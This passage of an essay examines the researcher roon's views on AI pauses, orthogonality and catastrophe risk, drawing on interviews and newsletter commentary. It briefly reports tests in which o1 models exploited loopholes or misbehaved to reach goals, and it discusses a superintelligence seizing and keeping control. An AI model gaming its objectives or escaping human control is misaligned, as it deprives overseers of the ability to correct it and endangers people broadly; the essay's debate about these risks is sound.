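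The interview also lends some support to Leahy's suspicion that roon chose the work first and called it a duty later. In 2024 roon wrote that he was fulfilling his duty "long before the market rewarded me". But when Shapira asked whether he had thought of his life that way in 2021 or earlier, he said "Absolutely not" and that he was just having fun. He may have been thinking mainly of his Twitter posts, which he went on to discuss.

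roon had told Shapira that the chance of total doom, in which nearly everything people value is lost, was probably below 1 per cent. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said in his introduction that he thought the evidence didn't support so low a number. He worried that young researchers had learned to value process over outcomes while assuming they were the good guys, and he asked what level of risk they wanted the rest of humanity to accept. An engineer can reasonably ignore a 1 per cent chance that his project will fail, but a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts on average to about 80 million deaths, and the people who bear that risk never took on the duty.

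### Would a pause be wasted?

roon went back to the subject in April 2026. *roon (@tszzl)* and a second summary that also looks machine-written, *@tszzl (roon)* (2026), both date the post to April 20. He wrote that in every complex system "you deal with problems as they come up", and that a pause in AI development would be "entirely squandered". In a follow-up he rejected what he called the strong orthogonality thesis. Philosophers use "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. roon was talking about organisations: those that are good at making AI capable are also good at aligning it. If so, a pause would stop much of the best safety work along with everything else.

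In *AI #165*, published that same week, Mowshowitz replied briefly and sarcastically that on roon's view you could build superintelligence first and improvise afterwards, because "you'd totally have space to fix it". Investigators can study a plane crash to make the next plane safer, but if a superintelligence took control and kept it, nobody could apply the lesson.

roon can reply that small failures usually come before large ones. He and Shapira had discussed tests in which OpenAI's o1 models exploited loopholes or misbehaved to reach a goal. He compared this to having a child whose exploits make you proud even as you wish you could control them better, and said that none of it had been truly dangerous. That's a fair description of how people find out about problems. They also need time to fix them before the next model arrives, and time is what a pause would provide.

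The same issue, *AI #165*, has some evidence on whether they would use it well. Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and Mozilla had used it to fix 271 bugs in the Firefox browser. This delayed release without pausing development, but Mozilla made good use of the time. However, a small group from an online forum got into Mythos without permission, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected Chinese models to match its hacking abilities within six to twelve months. So the delay was useful but probably short. A longer one would need an agreement that included the Chinese developers, which is Bilge's point on an international scale.

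Two days after the pause post, roon wrote something that fits badly with his advice from 2024. He said the sort of person who freaks out is "also part of the wonderful complex system of ..." and helps to make catastrophe unlikely by freaking out. On the same day he predicted that technologists would worry about each other and then "eventually lose to the sanders-mamdani-khan butlerian jihad". The names belong to politicians and officials on the American left, and the Butlerian Jihad is the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The prediction reads like a joke, but someone who thought no one could control AGI would have no reason to expect politicians to beat the people building it.

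roon had come close to this view when he discussed nuclear war with Shapira. He credited humanity's survival to governments and even "the individual switch operators", who decided not to have a war, rather than to luck. Shapira was less reassured, arguing that a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to roughly even odds over seventy years, and that surviving doesn't show the risk was safe to take. But if roon is right about the operators, the world was lucky that none of them had concluded that the outcome was out of their hands.

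### If AGI is coming anyway

Even if roon was right in 2024 that nothing could have prevented AGI, it would still be uncertain whether one company or a thousand would own it, whether people could switch it off, and whether their decisions would matter twenty years later. Once physicists understood fission, somebody was probably going to build a bomb. But Congress still had a choice when it put the American programme under civilian control in 1946, as did governments when they later signed treaties to limit their arsenals.

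roon's own optimism depends on what people do about AGI, and not just on its arrival. Labenz traced it partly to roon's confidence that the good guys will build powerful AI first, and partly to his belief that competing AI systems will moderate one another. Neither would matter if AGI's arrival decided everything that followed. And in May 2026, according to *@tszzl (roon)*, roon called it "intolerable" for any one group to control the "meta ethical properties of superintelligence", roughly the standards by which it decides what is good. There is little point in refusing to tolerate something unless somebody can still prevent it.
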